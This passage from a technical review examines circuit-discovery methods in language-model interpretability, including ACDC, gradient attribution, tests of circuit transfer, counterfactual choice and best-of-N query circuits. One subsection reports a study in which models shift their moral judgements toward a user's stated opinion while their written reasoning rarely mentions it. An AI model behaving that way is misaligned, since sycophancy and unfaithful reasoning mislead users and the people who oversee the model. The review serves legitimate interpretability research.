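Later studies seem to have adopted the position-aware scores more readily than the schemas. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use PEAP to study how five language models rate texts on a scale from 1 to 5. In one task, the models rate whether a sentence is grammatical. The good and bad examples in each pair have the same number of tokens, but different pairs have different lengths. To combine the pairs, the study counts positions from the end of the prompt, so the last token is always −1.

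Counting positions from the end aligns the end of each prompt exactly, because every prompt for a task closes with the same question and the word "Rating:". It doesn't align the texts being rated. The ungrammatical word may be at −22 in one pair and at −27 in another, and in a task with two sentences, position −30 can fall in the first sentence for one pair and in the second for another. The score of an edge that matters at the ungrammatical word is therefore split across many positions, while the score of an edge at the closing question is all at one position.

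The study finds that the components shared between rating tasks are mostly in the middle and late layers. Counting token positions from the end could contribute to this result, since information about the text has often moved towards the last tokens by those layers. This could be tested with a simple schema that has one span for the text and one for each token of the question.

Feldhus and colleagues do correct for cancellation between pairs. In half of their pairs, the clean text deserves the higher rating, and in the other half the counterfactual does. An edge that carries the judgement might then score +3 on half of the pairs and −3 on the others. They multiply each score by

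$$m = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{EV}_{\text{clean}} - \text{EV}_{\text{corr}})$$

where EV is the average rating that the model predicts, weighted by probability, for the clean text and for the counterfactual. Both halves then score +3. This works because the sign of the expected effect is known for each pair. It doesn't help with opposite effects at different positions of the same text.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Haklay and colleagues as a reason for caution about its own results. The paper compares circuits for copying common and rare tokens using ACDC, which decides once for all positions whether to keep an edge. If common tokens need an edge at one position and rare tokens need it at another, a circuit found on common tokens will also work on rare ones, and the two circuits will look more alike than they are.

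Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for this by comparing how the attribution of shared edges is distributed over positions. The distributions were less similar between groups of tokens than between repeated samples from the same group. The difference in cosine similarity was statistically clear but only 0.002 to 0.006, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. They could make this comparison without a schema because all their prompts follow a fixed template.

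## How the choice of texts and counterfactuals changes the circuit found

Averaging scores over hundreds of pairs assumes that the model processes all the texts in the same way. Researchers can check this by searching for a circuit on each of two different sets of pairs and comparing the results. The circuits usually differ, and several studies from 2026 disagree about what the differences mean.

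Circuits found on different texts can differ because the model uses different mechanisms for those texts, or because it has several equivalent routes to the same answer. Suppose edges A and B both carry the answer, and either one is enough. ACDC removes an edge if its removal changes the output by less than a threshold, say 0.001. On sentences with common words, removing A changes the output by 0.0009 and removing B changes it by 0.0011, so ACDC removes A and keeps B. On sentences with rare words, the numbers happen to be reversed, so ACDC keeps A and removes B. The two circuits have no edges in common, although each would work on both kinds of sentence.

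### One task in many templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 samples of one task. The model must continue phrases such as "The book on the table" with a singular verb, and the counterfactual replaces "book" with "books". The dataset contains 15 sentence templates, each in a singular and a plural version.

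An unstable search would also produce different circuits, so they first improved the scoring. Multiplying an activation's total change by the average gradient is exact only if the activation changes evenly. In their counterexample, an activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, but the usual formula gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9. It therefore ranks this edge above another whose real effect is 1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in its own step:

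$$g(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\right)^\top \nabla_a M(x^k)$$

Here $x^0,\dots,x^K$ are evenly spaced points between the two texts and $a^k$ is the activation at point $k$. A stability test compared the circuits this method found on four sets of 1,000 samples from the same dataset. Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The circuits from this method overlapped at least as much as those from the usual formula, but they were not consistently more faithful.

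The template strongly affected the circuits found for single samples. In GPT-2 Small, these circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates trigger different circuits. They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because nobody can list all possible templates.

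The evidence for two groups is clear, but it does not fully support that conclusion. Since the 15 templates fall into only two groups, many of them must share much of their circuit. The number of circuits may therefore grow far more slowly than the number of templates.

The templates also differ in which word the counterfactual changes. In "The book from the shops", the edit changes the first noun, and attention heads have to carry its number to the end of the phrase. In "The teachers the parent", the edit changes the last word, so the number is already at the end. Patching would find different edges in these two cases even if the model handled all such phrases in the same way. The two groups may follow this division, which would be worth checking.

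Wu and colleagues tested only one pair of samples to see whether a circuit found on one text works on another. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second phrase, the full model gives the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. This advantage is 0.07 with the phrase's own circuit and −0.22 with the circuit from the first phrase. Wu and colleagues describe the negative result as pushing the model in the wrong direction. But the counterfactual, "The teachers the parents", calls for the other verb form, so an empty circuit would probably give a negative number too. The second phrase's circuit worked fairly well on the first phrase, with an advantage of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model.

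They also examined models that other researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights, since such models might use one compact circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 to 0.34 in the sparse models and 0.37 to 0.38 in two ordinary ones, so sparsity didn't produce a single shared circuit. However, the circuits still overlapped far more than chance would produce, since each contained about 5.2% of all edges and two random selections of that size would have a Jaccard index of only about 0.03.

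### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer much more systematically. They measure faithfulness relative to an empty circuit, in which every activation comes from the counterfactual:

$$F(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the counterfactual activations alone, and 1 means it matches the full model.

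They first mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset. Half of the prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =", and the other half were questions about which object was in a certain box (entity binding). Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Texts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
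| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixed dataset works on both tasks, although neither specialised circuit works on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a dataset involves only one mechanism. The mixed circuit also does better than the specialised one on entity binding, so a search doesn't always find the best edges for the texts it was run on.

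Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. For example, an indirect object sentence might have three people instead of two, or be in the passive voice. They found a circuit for each version from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from the others. The shortfall of circuit $i$ on version $j$ is

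$$\Delta_{i\to j} = F(C_j \text{ on } j) - F(C_i \text{ on } j)$$

They counted a transfer as failed if this shortfall was larger than sampling noise. The table combines the results for GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
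| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **136** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. But three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so this fraction mostly reflects that task. Some failures may be small, because any shortfall larger than noise counts as a failure. Others are large. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

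If transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs for which transfer fails in both directions as the strongest evidence for different mechanisms.

The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether each would work on the other's texts. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

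Rai and colleagues propose grouping the texts before averaging. Their method calculates an attribution score for every edge on each text, clusters texts with similar scores, and searches for one circuit per cluster. The clustering doesn't use labels for the task or version, so it suits ordinary text, where nobody knows in advance which texts belong together. The researchers treat the clusters only as hypotheses about mechanisms, and test whether the circuits are faithful to different texts. That test is necessary because attribution scores depend on the edit as well as the text. If half of the travel-blog pairs change a landmark and half change a river, the clusters may just reflect the choice of edit.

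### Common and rare words in one template

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and varied only the words. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, after which the model has to predict the target. The counterfactual replaces the repeated five with other words, so there is no longer a sequence to continue.

They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data, with 703 words and the same mix of word lengths in each band. In four conditions, every word in a prompt came from the same band. A fifth condition combined the bands in proportion to word frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC on three separately drawn datasets per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

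| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. The effect is statistically clear in all five models but small compared with the variation between repeated searches on the same frequency band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges recur in all three searches on one band, yet the circuits work equally well on each other's test sets. Without the repeated searches, an overlap of 0.366 between two bands would have looked like strong evidence for separate mechanisms.

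Bayat Makou and colleagues call the edges that occur in all five conditions the universal core. On its own, this core retains 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. In the four larger models, adding the edges that occur in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

The main transfer test measures how much accuracy improves when the core gains further edges from one band's circuit. Transfer efficiency is the average improvement on the other conditions divided by the improvement on the circuit's own condition:

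$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain on other conditions}}{\text{gain on own condition}}$$

For Pythia-1.4B, the gains are 0.733 and 0.756, so the efficiency is 97%. The lowest efficiency is 81%, for Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges improves accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The added edges seem to include everything in the circuit outside the core, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them as those that occur in only one condition. For Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy of 0.124 plus the gain of 0.756 makes 0.880, almost exactly the full circuit's 0.879, and the same holds for the other four models. On this reading, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well, but it doesn't isolate the edges unique to one band.

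Transfer also depends on direction, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reach only 72% on rare words. Rai and colleagues would probably count many of these pairs as transferring one way only. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for the rarest band retain 3.2% of the model's edges and those for the most common band retain 2.5%. This is plausible, but they would need to compare circuits of equal size to confirm it.

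All of these tests keep exactly the edges that ACDC selected. Many other studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. Testing the universal core of Pythia-1.4B this way raises its accuracy from 12% to 97%. The additional edges could easily make circuits from different texts appear to transfer even if the selected edges did not.

The gradient-based method selected mostly different edges than ACDC did, and its circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own band. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, the average advantage was at most 1.9 percentage points and was statistically clear in only one of the five models.

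A third check was to swap the residual stream at the final token between texts from the same band or from different bands. In the models above 70M, the output followed the source text at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism because the swap worked best late in the model, for example at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the activation may already contain the answer. A model could calculate the answer differently for each band and still store it in the same form.

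### A control with two known mechanisms

To check that the test can detect poor transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates which rule to follow. One rule is to find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word that came after it. The other is to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

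Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying and spared the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in those layers had the opposite effect. These ablations, done before running ACDC, confirmed that these models used different components for the two rules.

ACDC then found different circuits for different rules, as one would expect if the mechanisms differ. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and a transfer efficiency of −6%.

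The control shows that the method can detect a complete separation between mechanisms. It is less informative about partial differences, because the researchers built the task to separate the rules and used only models in which the separation was clear. In the word-frequency experiment, the smallest advantage the test could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

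### The advantage under three ablations

The circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation. One possible reason is that the counterfactual words come from the same band as the clean ones, so ACDC selects edges that work well alongside activations typical of that band. On another band, both the text and these background activations change. Zero ablation would remove this source of advantage because it uses the same zeros for every band.

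They therefore tested the same circuits with other replacement values. The table shows each circuit's gain on its own condition minus its average gain on the other conditions.

| Pythia model | Resample ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| 1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| 1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

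With zero ablation, the advantage practically disappears in the four larger models. In the three largest, however, the circuits gain at most 0.004 in accuracy, which is too little for an advantage to show. Pythia-160M is the most informative case because its circuits still gain 0.127, and the gain is equal on all bands.

With mean ablation, the advantage is no longer statistically significant in any model. In the three largest models, however, it is two to four times as large as with resampling, but noisier. The means come from counterfactual texts and may preserve a band's typical activations. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn, when discussing subject-verb agreement, that significance under one ablation and not another doesn't show that the two ablations disagree, and the same caution applies here. Results from one model support the resampling explanation, but the question remains open for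 the larger models.

### When one circuit contains another

The Jaccard index can't distinguish a small circuit inside a larger one from two circuits that partly overlap. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures recall, the share of one circuit's components that another circuit contains. Suppose circuits of 140 and 170 components share 126. Their Jaccard index is 126/184, or 0.68. The larger circuit contains 90% of the smaller one's components, and the smaller contains 74% of the larger one's.

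One study examined models that predict a hidden amino acid in a protein. A segment of the protein occurs twice, so the model can recover the hidden amino acid from the other copy. The counterfactual replaces every amino acid in that other copy with the one that most readily takes its place in evolution. Each replacement is a single token, so the positions stay aligned.

This counterfactual changes the exact sequence but preserves many of its biochemical properties. Patching may therefore underestimate the effect of components that respond only to a class of similar amino acids, just as the name swap tends to miss heads that detect only repetition. Random replacements would also change the class.

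Pomerants and colleagues compared three kinds of text: random sequences with an exact repeat, natural proteins with an exact repeat, and natural proteins whose copies differ in up to half of their amino acids. For each kind, they found circuits from five samples and tested them on all three kinds.

In ESM-3, the circuit for inexact repeats contained most of the components of the two circuits for exact repeats, and it did at least as well on exact repeats as those circuits did. The circuits for exact repeats didn't fully work on inexact ones. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that all three tasks share a mechanism and that inexact repeats need additional components. The overlap and transfer results both support this, but circuit size could again contribute to them, since the circuit for inexact repeats uses about 17% of the model's components and the others about 14%.

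### The same components for different tasks

Finding the same components doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined six tasks in five models, including arithmetic, indirect objects and school science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of that task's 1,000 texts.

These circuits were very consistent across texts. At the median, 89% of a single text's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 4% for circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

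The study tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks by ablating the circuit of one task and measuring accuracy on another. With the gradient-based method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the important components were MLPs that every task needs. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific.

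A consistent circuit may therefore describe what the model needs for almost any text. The attribution method also affected the circuit more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the gradient-based circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

This helps explain why the study found such consistency while Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between some templates. The study compared whole components and Wu and colleagues compared edges, and two circuits can use the same MLPs but connect them differently.

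### Different mechanisms or interchangeable selections

Several tests can help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If the circuits are interchangeable | If the mechanisms differ | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on new texts of the same kind | The circuits differ about as much as between kinds of text | They differ much less | Wu and colleagues, Bayat Makou and colleagues, Pomerants and colleagues |
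| Use each circuit on the other kind of text | It works about as well as the circuit found there | It does clearly worse | Rai and colleagues, Bayat Makou and colleagues, Pomerants and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues on one pair |
| Keep only edges found on most kinds of text | Performance hardly drops | Performance drops | Bayat Makou and colleagues |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the structure, and their circuits mostly transferred, whereas Rai and colleagues also changed the structure, and most of their circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction. The studies agree on the task they share, continuing a repeated sequence, where circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of versions that Rai and colleagues tested.

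Redundancy probably explains many differences between circuits, but not the large failures of transfer in entity binding and some indirect object sentences. Travel blogs differ in structure, order and the number of clues, so they probably resemble the cases where transfer fails more than those where redundancy explains the differences.

A circuit that transfers to other texts isn't necessarily the one the full model uses on them. Suppose a model uses route A for common words and route B for rare ones, although each route could handle both. Both circuits would transfer, because the test measures what a circuit can do when everything else is ablated, not which route the full model normally uses. One could instead remove the circuit for common words from the full model and test the model on rare words, but a backup route might compensate even if the model normally uses the removed circuit for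 them.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each circuit and tested the model on the condition where that circuit was found, accuracy fell to 0.4% or less. This rules out the simplest form of redundancy, in which a complete second route remains after the first is removed. The circuits are more likely variations around a common set of edges. The researchers acknowledge that they would need targeted ablations of several circuits to establish whether the model has independent routes.

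### Discovering with one counterfactual and evaluating with another

In most of these comparisons, the clean texts differ, so the circuits may differ because the model processes the texts differently. Changing only the counterfactual rules out this explanation, because the model's computation on the clean text stays the same. If the circuits still differ, either the counterfactuals reveal different parts of that computation or the search has selected different edges from a redundant set.

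A transfer test can separate these two cases. Let $C_i$ be the circuit found with counterfactual $x'_i$. To evaluate it with counterfactual $x'_j$, we keep the circuit's activations from the clean text and take all others from $x'_j$:

$$F_{ij} = \frac{M(x \mid C_i, x'_j) - M(x'_j)}{M(x) - M(x'_j)}$$

The usual faithfulness test, $F_{ii}$, uses the same counterfactual for discovery and evaluation. It can't detect that a component is missing from the circuit if the component's activation is the same in $x$ and $x'_i$. With a different counterfactual, the component's activation may differ from its activation in $x$, and omitting the component then lowers the score.

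For the indirect object task, the two counterfactuals could be the name swap, which keeps the repetition, and three unrelated names. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Counterfactual used for discovery | Evaluated with the swap | Evaluated with three new names |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Three new names | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The circuit found with the swap scores well in the usual test but loses half its faithfulness when the repetition is also removed. It probably lacks the heads that detect a repeated name. The other circuit works in both cases. If all four scores had been near 0.9, the circuits would have been interchangeable for this purpose, even if they shared few edges.

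Pomerants and colleagues also try other types of counterfactual for their proteins, and their measures of recall and cross-faithfulness are well suited to comparing the resulting circuits. Recall shows whether one circuit contains the other, and cross-faithfulness shows whether the missing parts matter.

The circuits being compared should have the same number of edges, so that a larger one doesn't score higher just because of its size. The output measure should also stay the same, including the wrong answer used in a logit difference. Repeating the search with the same counterfactual on new texts shows how much the scores vary by chance.

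Small denominators can also distort these scores. Wu and colleagues traced the most extreme faithfulness scores to small denominators, even when each text had its own circuit. They recommend dividing the average numerator by the average denominator instead of averaging the ratios.

Finding the 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 per circuit, so repeating the search for every counterfactual takes a lot of compute. Gradient-based searches need much less, and evaluating a finished circuit with another counterfactual requires no new search.

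For the travel-blog sentence, a researcher could find a circuit using a counterfactual that changes only "Colosseum", then evaluate it with one that also changes "Tiber" and "carbonara". The search will tend to leave out parts of the model that process "Tiber" and "carbonara", because those words are the same in the original and the first counterfactual. If faithfulness falls in the evaluation, the circuit explains how the model uses "Colosseum" but not how it predicts "Rome" from the whole sentence. This test is harder to run on ordinary text than on a template because both counterfactuals have to align with the original.

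## Causal analysis of unedited text

Nearly all the circuits discussed so far were found using template sentences. A few recent studies start from text that people wrote for other purposes, but each still edits or adds to the text to create the input for a second run. Other methods don't need a second text, but still compare each component with a baseline, such as zero or random noise.

### Twenty sentences from a treebank

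*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) studies sentences in which a word like "who" stands for a missing object. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her". The paper's templates cover seven constructions of this kind, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the word or phrase that stands for the missing object.

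For these pairs, their measure amounts to the change in the odds between the two continuations:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_s\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{patched}}(y_s\mid b)}{p_{\text{patched}}(y_b\mid b)}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the sentence that receives the patch, $y_b$ is its normal continuation, and $y_s$ is the continuation of the sentence that supplies the value. If the full stop is four times as likely as "her" before the patch and half as likely as "her" after it, the score is log(4 × 2), or about 2.1.

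In Pythia 1B, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 had high scores at the last token across the constructions. Kumon and Yanaka then patched 20 sentences with embedded questions like "knows who" from the English Web Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated web text. The same three heads had high scores, and the residual stream scores followed the same pattern across layers.

Kumon and Yanaka don't say in the paper how they made the second sentence of each pair. The obvious edit would be to change "who" to "that", which would usually preserve the token count. If they did this, only the clean half of each pair is natural text.

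The replication makes it unlikely that the three heads matter only for the templates' vocabulary and sentence frames. It can't show how often they matter, because the scores are averages, which can stay high even if a few sentences work differently. Even if the heads had mattered in all 20 sentences, up to about 14% of such sentences could be exceptions (at 95% confidence). The test also covers only embedded questions, which are about 15 times as frequent in this treebank as pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the dancer is listening to is", so the results for rarer constructions still come from templates. Finally, a single word decides the answer in each test sentence, whereas the travel-blog sentence has three clues.

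Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5, which requires no second text. This improved or maintained accuracy on grammar tests with missing objects. It also helped with some sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject, so the heads may have a more general function than the patching experiment suggested.

### A circuit for one prompt

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) try to explain why a model gives a particular answer to a particular prompt. They call such an explanation a query circuit, in contrast to a capability circuit, which researchers find by averaging over a dataset. Besides indirect object sentences and arithmetic, they use exam-style multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC Challenge. These questions were not written for patching, and their wording varies widely. But they all have the same format and the answer is always a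 single letter, so it is easy to choose a wrong answer for the logit difference.

Wu and Barez create the counterfactual by replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeping the answer options. The circuit should therefore contain the connections that relate the question to the options. They contrast this with the MIB benchmark, which changes the options' labels, for example from letters to numbers, and so mainly finds connections that match labels. Their edit works for any multiple-choice question without searching for similar words. But it usually changes the length of the text, and they don't explain how they align the two versions, even though their method interpolates between their token embeddings.

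The edit also doesn't always remove the behaviour. The table shows three marketing questions, with the output measured as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question and circuit size | Model, original | Model, counterfactual | Circuit | Usual faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5,000 edges) | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
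| 2 (250,000 edges) | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 (5,000 edges) | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the second question, the model does better when it can't see the question. On the third, it still clearly prefers the right option. The usual faithfulness score falls outside the range from 0 to 1 in all three cases. Wu and Barez replace it with Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF):

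$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1-\min\left(\left|\frac{M(x)-M(C)}{M(x)-M(x')}\right|,\,1\right)$$

A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model, and 0 if it misses by at least the distance between the model's two runs. Limiting scores to this range keeps outliers from dominating an average, but it doesn't correct for an unsuitable counterfactual. The second circuit gets 0.68 even though removing the question made the right answer more likely. Random circuits average about 0.1 to 0.2 on the exam questions, so chance performance is above zero.

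### Choosing the best of ten circuits

Gradient-based scoring works poorly on a single prompt. In GPT-2 Small, 1,000-edge circuits found on individual indirect object sentences recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for one circuit of the same size found on the whole dataset. On astronomy questions, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did better than random ones only once they included about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total.

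Wu and Barez suspect two causes: gradients are noisy and a single prompt gives nothing to average over, and the method scores each edge separately although edges work together. Suppose an answer needs edges A and B, and the circuit is limited to two edges. On the original prompt, A scores 0.90, B 0.49 and an irrelevant edge 0.50, so the circuit includes the irrelevant edge instead of B and fails. On a paraphrase, B scores 0.51 and the irrelevant edge 0.47, so the circuit contains both A and B and also works on the original prompt.

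Best-of-N sampling makes use of such differences:

1. GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases of the question. For indirect object sentences, nine other sentences from the dataset serve as paraphrases, and for arithmetic, the numbers change order.
2. The gradient method scores every edge on the original prompt and on each paraphrase.
3. Each set of scores gives one circuit of the chosen size, made up of the edges with the highest scores.
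4. All the circuits run on the original prompt, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest NDF.

On MMLU, the selected circuits reached an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. Circuits from the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges to match that score. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, selected circuits of 5,000 edges reached about 0.4. Averaging the edge scores over the original and its paraphrases was no better than using the original alone, so the improvement comes from selecting among separate circuits. The procedure took about 132 seconds per question, compared with 10 seconds for the gradient method at the same settings.

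### Does the selected circuit explain the original prompt?

The selection uses the same prompt and measure as the final evaluation, so the reported scores are biased upwards. If the scores of ten circuits were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the highest score would average 0.91.

Luck alone can't explain the results, though. On the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Wu and Barez also made candidates by adding noise to the original prompt's edge scores, or by randomly replacing 10% or 30% of its circuit's edges. These methods also had some success finding small faithful circuits, although paraphrases worked better. Part of the gain therefore comes from trying variations on the original circuit, whether or not they come from a paraphrase.

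For one indirect object sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges: the capability circuit, the circuit from the sentence itself and the circuits from five paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. Across sentences, circuits from a prompt and its paraphrases had an average Jaccard index of about 0.3, whereas two random circuits of 500 edges would have an index below 0.01. This overlap suggests that the circuits are variants of one mechanism. But the "paraphrases" are sentences from the same task with different words, and the paper doesn't report the overlap for exam questions.

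Wu and Barez also ablated each circuit and tested the rest of the model. It scored poorly, which they interpret as evidence that the circuits are necessary. However, it scored just as poorly when they ablated circuits from the weaker methods, so this test gives no reason to prefer the selected circuits.

A further experiment evaluates circuits by a measure other than the score used to select them. On prompts such as "The doctor said that", GPT-2 Small strongly favours one gender for the next pronoun. For 32 of these prompts, Wu and Barez used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the best and worst of ten circuits, then set those features to zero. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst, so a high NDF is some indication that a circuit is useful for changing the model. Measured as a probability, though, the bias fell by only 0.06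 from 0.54, even with the best circuits.

A circuit selected from paraphrases shows that a small part of the model can roughly reproduce the original answer's margin, but not that the full model relies on that part. Besides evaluating the circuit with a second counterfactual, researchers could check whether it also reproduces the probabilities of tokens that weren't used to select it. For the travel-blog sentence, they could select the circuit by the difference between "Rome" and "Paris" and then check it on "Florence" and "Naples".

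### Patching questions and line breaks

Scruples is a dataset of personal stories with readers' judgements about whether the author was in the wrong. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, put the unedited stories in a fixed prompt that asks for such a judgement. The second prompt in each pair adds the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The stories are natural text, but the feature under study is this added sentence, which is the same in every pair.

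The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Keyword and manual searches found mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek. The written reasoning therefore often doesn't show the suggestion's influence.

Im and colleagues compare the two prompts on the same stored response, as Generative Causal Mediation also does, and measure how the next-token probabilities differ at each point. The response tokens correspond one to one, even though the suggestion makes one prompt longer. To find where the suggestion acts, they train a small network to edit the residual stream in a middle layer so that the run with one prompt produces the same predictions as the run with the other. The training compares only outputs, so the prompts' tokens don't need to match.

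Matching the activations worked less well than matching the outputs. For DeepSeek, it recovered 20.4% of the difference in predictions, compared with 47.8%. For Gemma, it could move the predictions further away. An edited activation can evidently be close to the real one and still have different effects.

As with HyperDAS, a trained network may create an effect instead of finding one, so Im and colleagues used it only to decide where to patch. Its most influential edits were often at tokens in the question after the story, which begins "Is the author in the wrong?", and at what they call filler tokens (line breaks and indentation for Gemma, line breaks and punctuation for DeepSeek).

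They then patched each group all at once with real activations from the other run. They measured recovery as the share of the KL divergence between the two runs that the patch removed, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.42 counts as 16%. Patching the filler tokens recovered 11.4% for Gemma, and patching the question recovered 11.3% for DeepSeek. Patching both groups together recovered 16.2% for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Depending on the patch, recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times the recovery from patching the same number of random tokens.

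Grouping tokens by function suits ordinary text because a program can find line breaks and a fixed question in any prompt. The stories don't need to contain the same events or follow a schema. However, a result for a whole group doesn't show which tokens in the group matter.

More than 80% of the difference remains after the patches. Other tokens may carry some of it, and later layers may still attend directly to the suggestion in the prompt. The added sentence also shifts every later token, but the random patches involve the same shift, so it probably doesn't explain the advantage of the chosen groups. Im and colleagues tested only this one suggestion. A neutral remark of the same length, such as one about how long the story is, would show whether these tokens carry the user's opinion or just the fact that the user made a comment.

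### Learned noise as a replacement

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, find circuits without counterfactual texts by replacing part of each activation with noise:

$$\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

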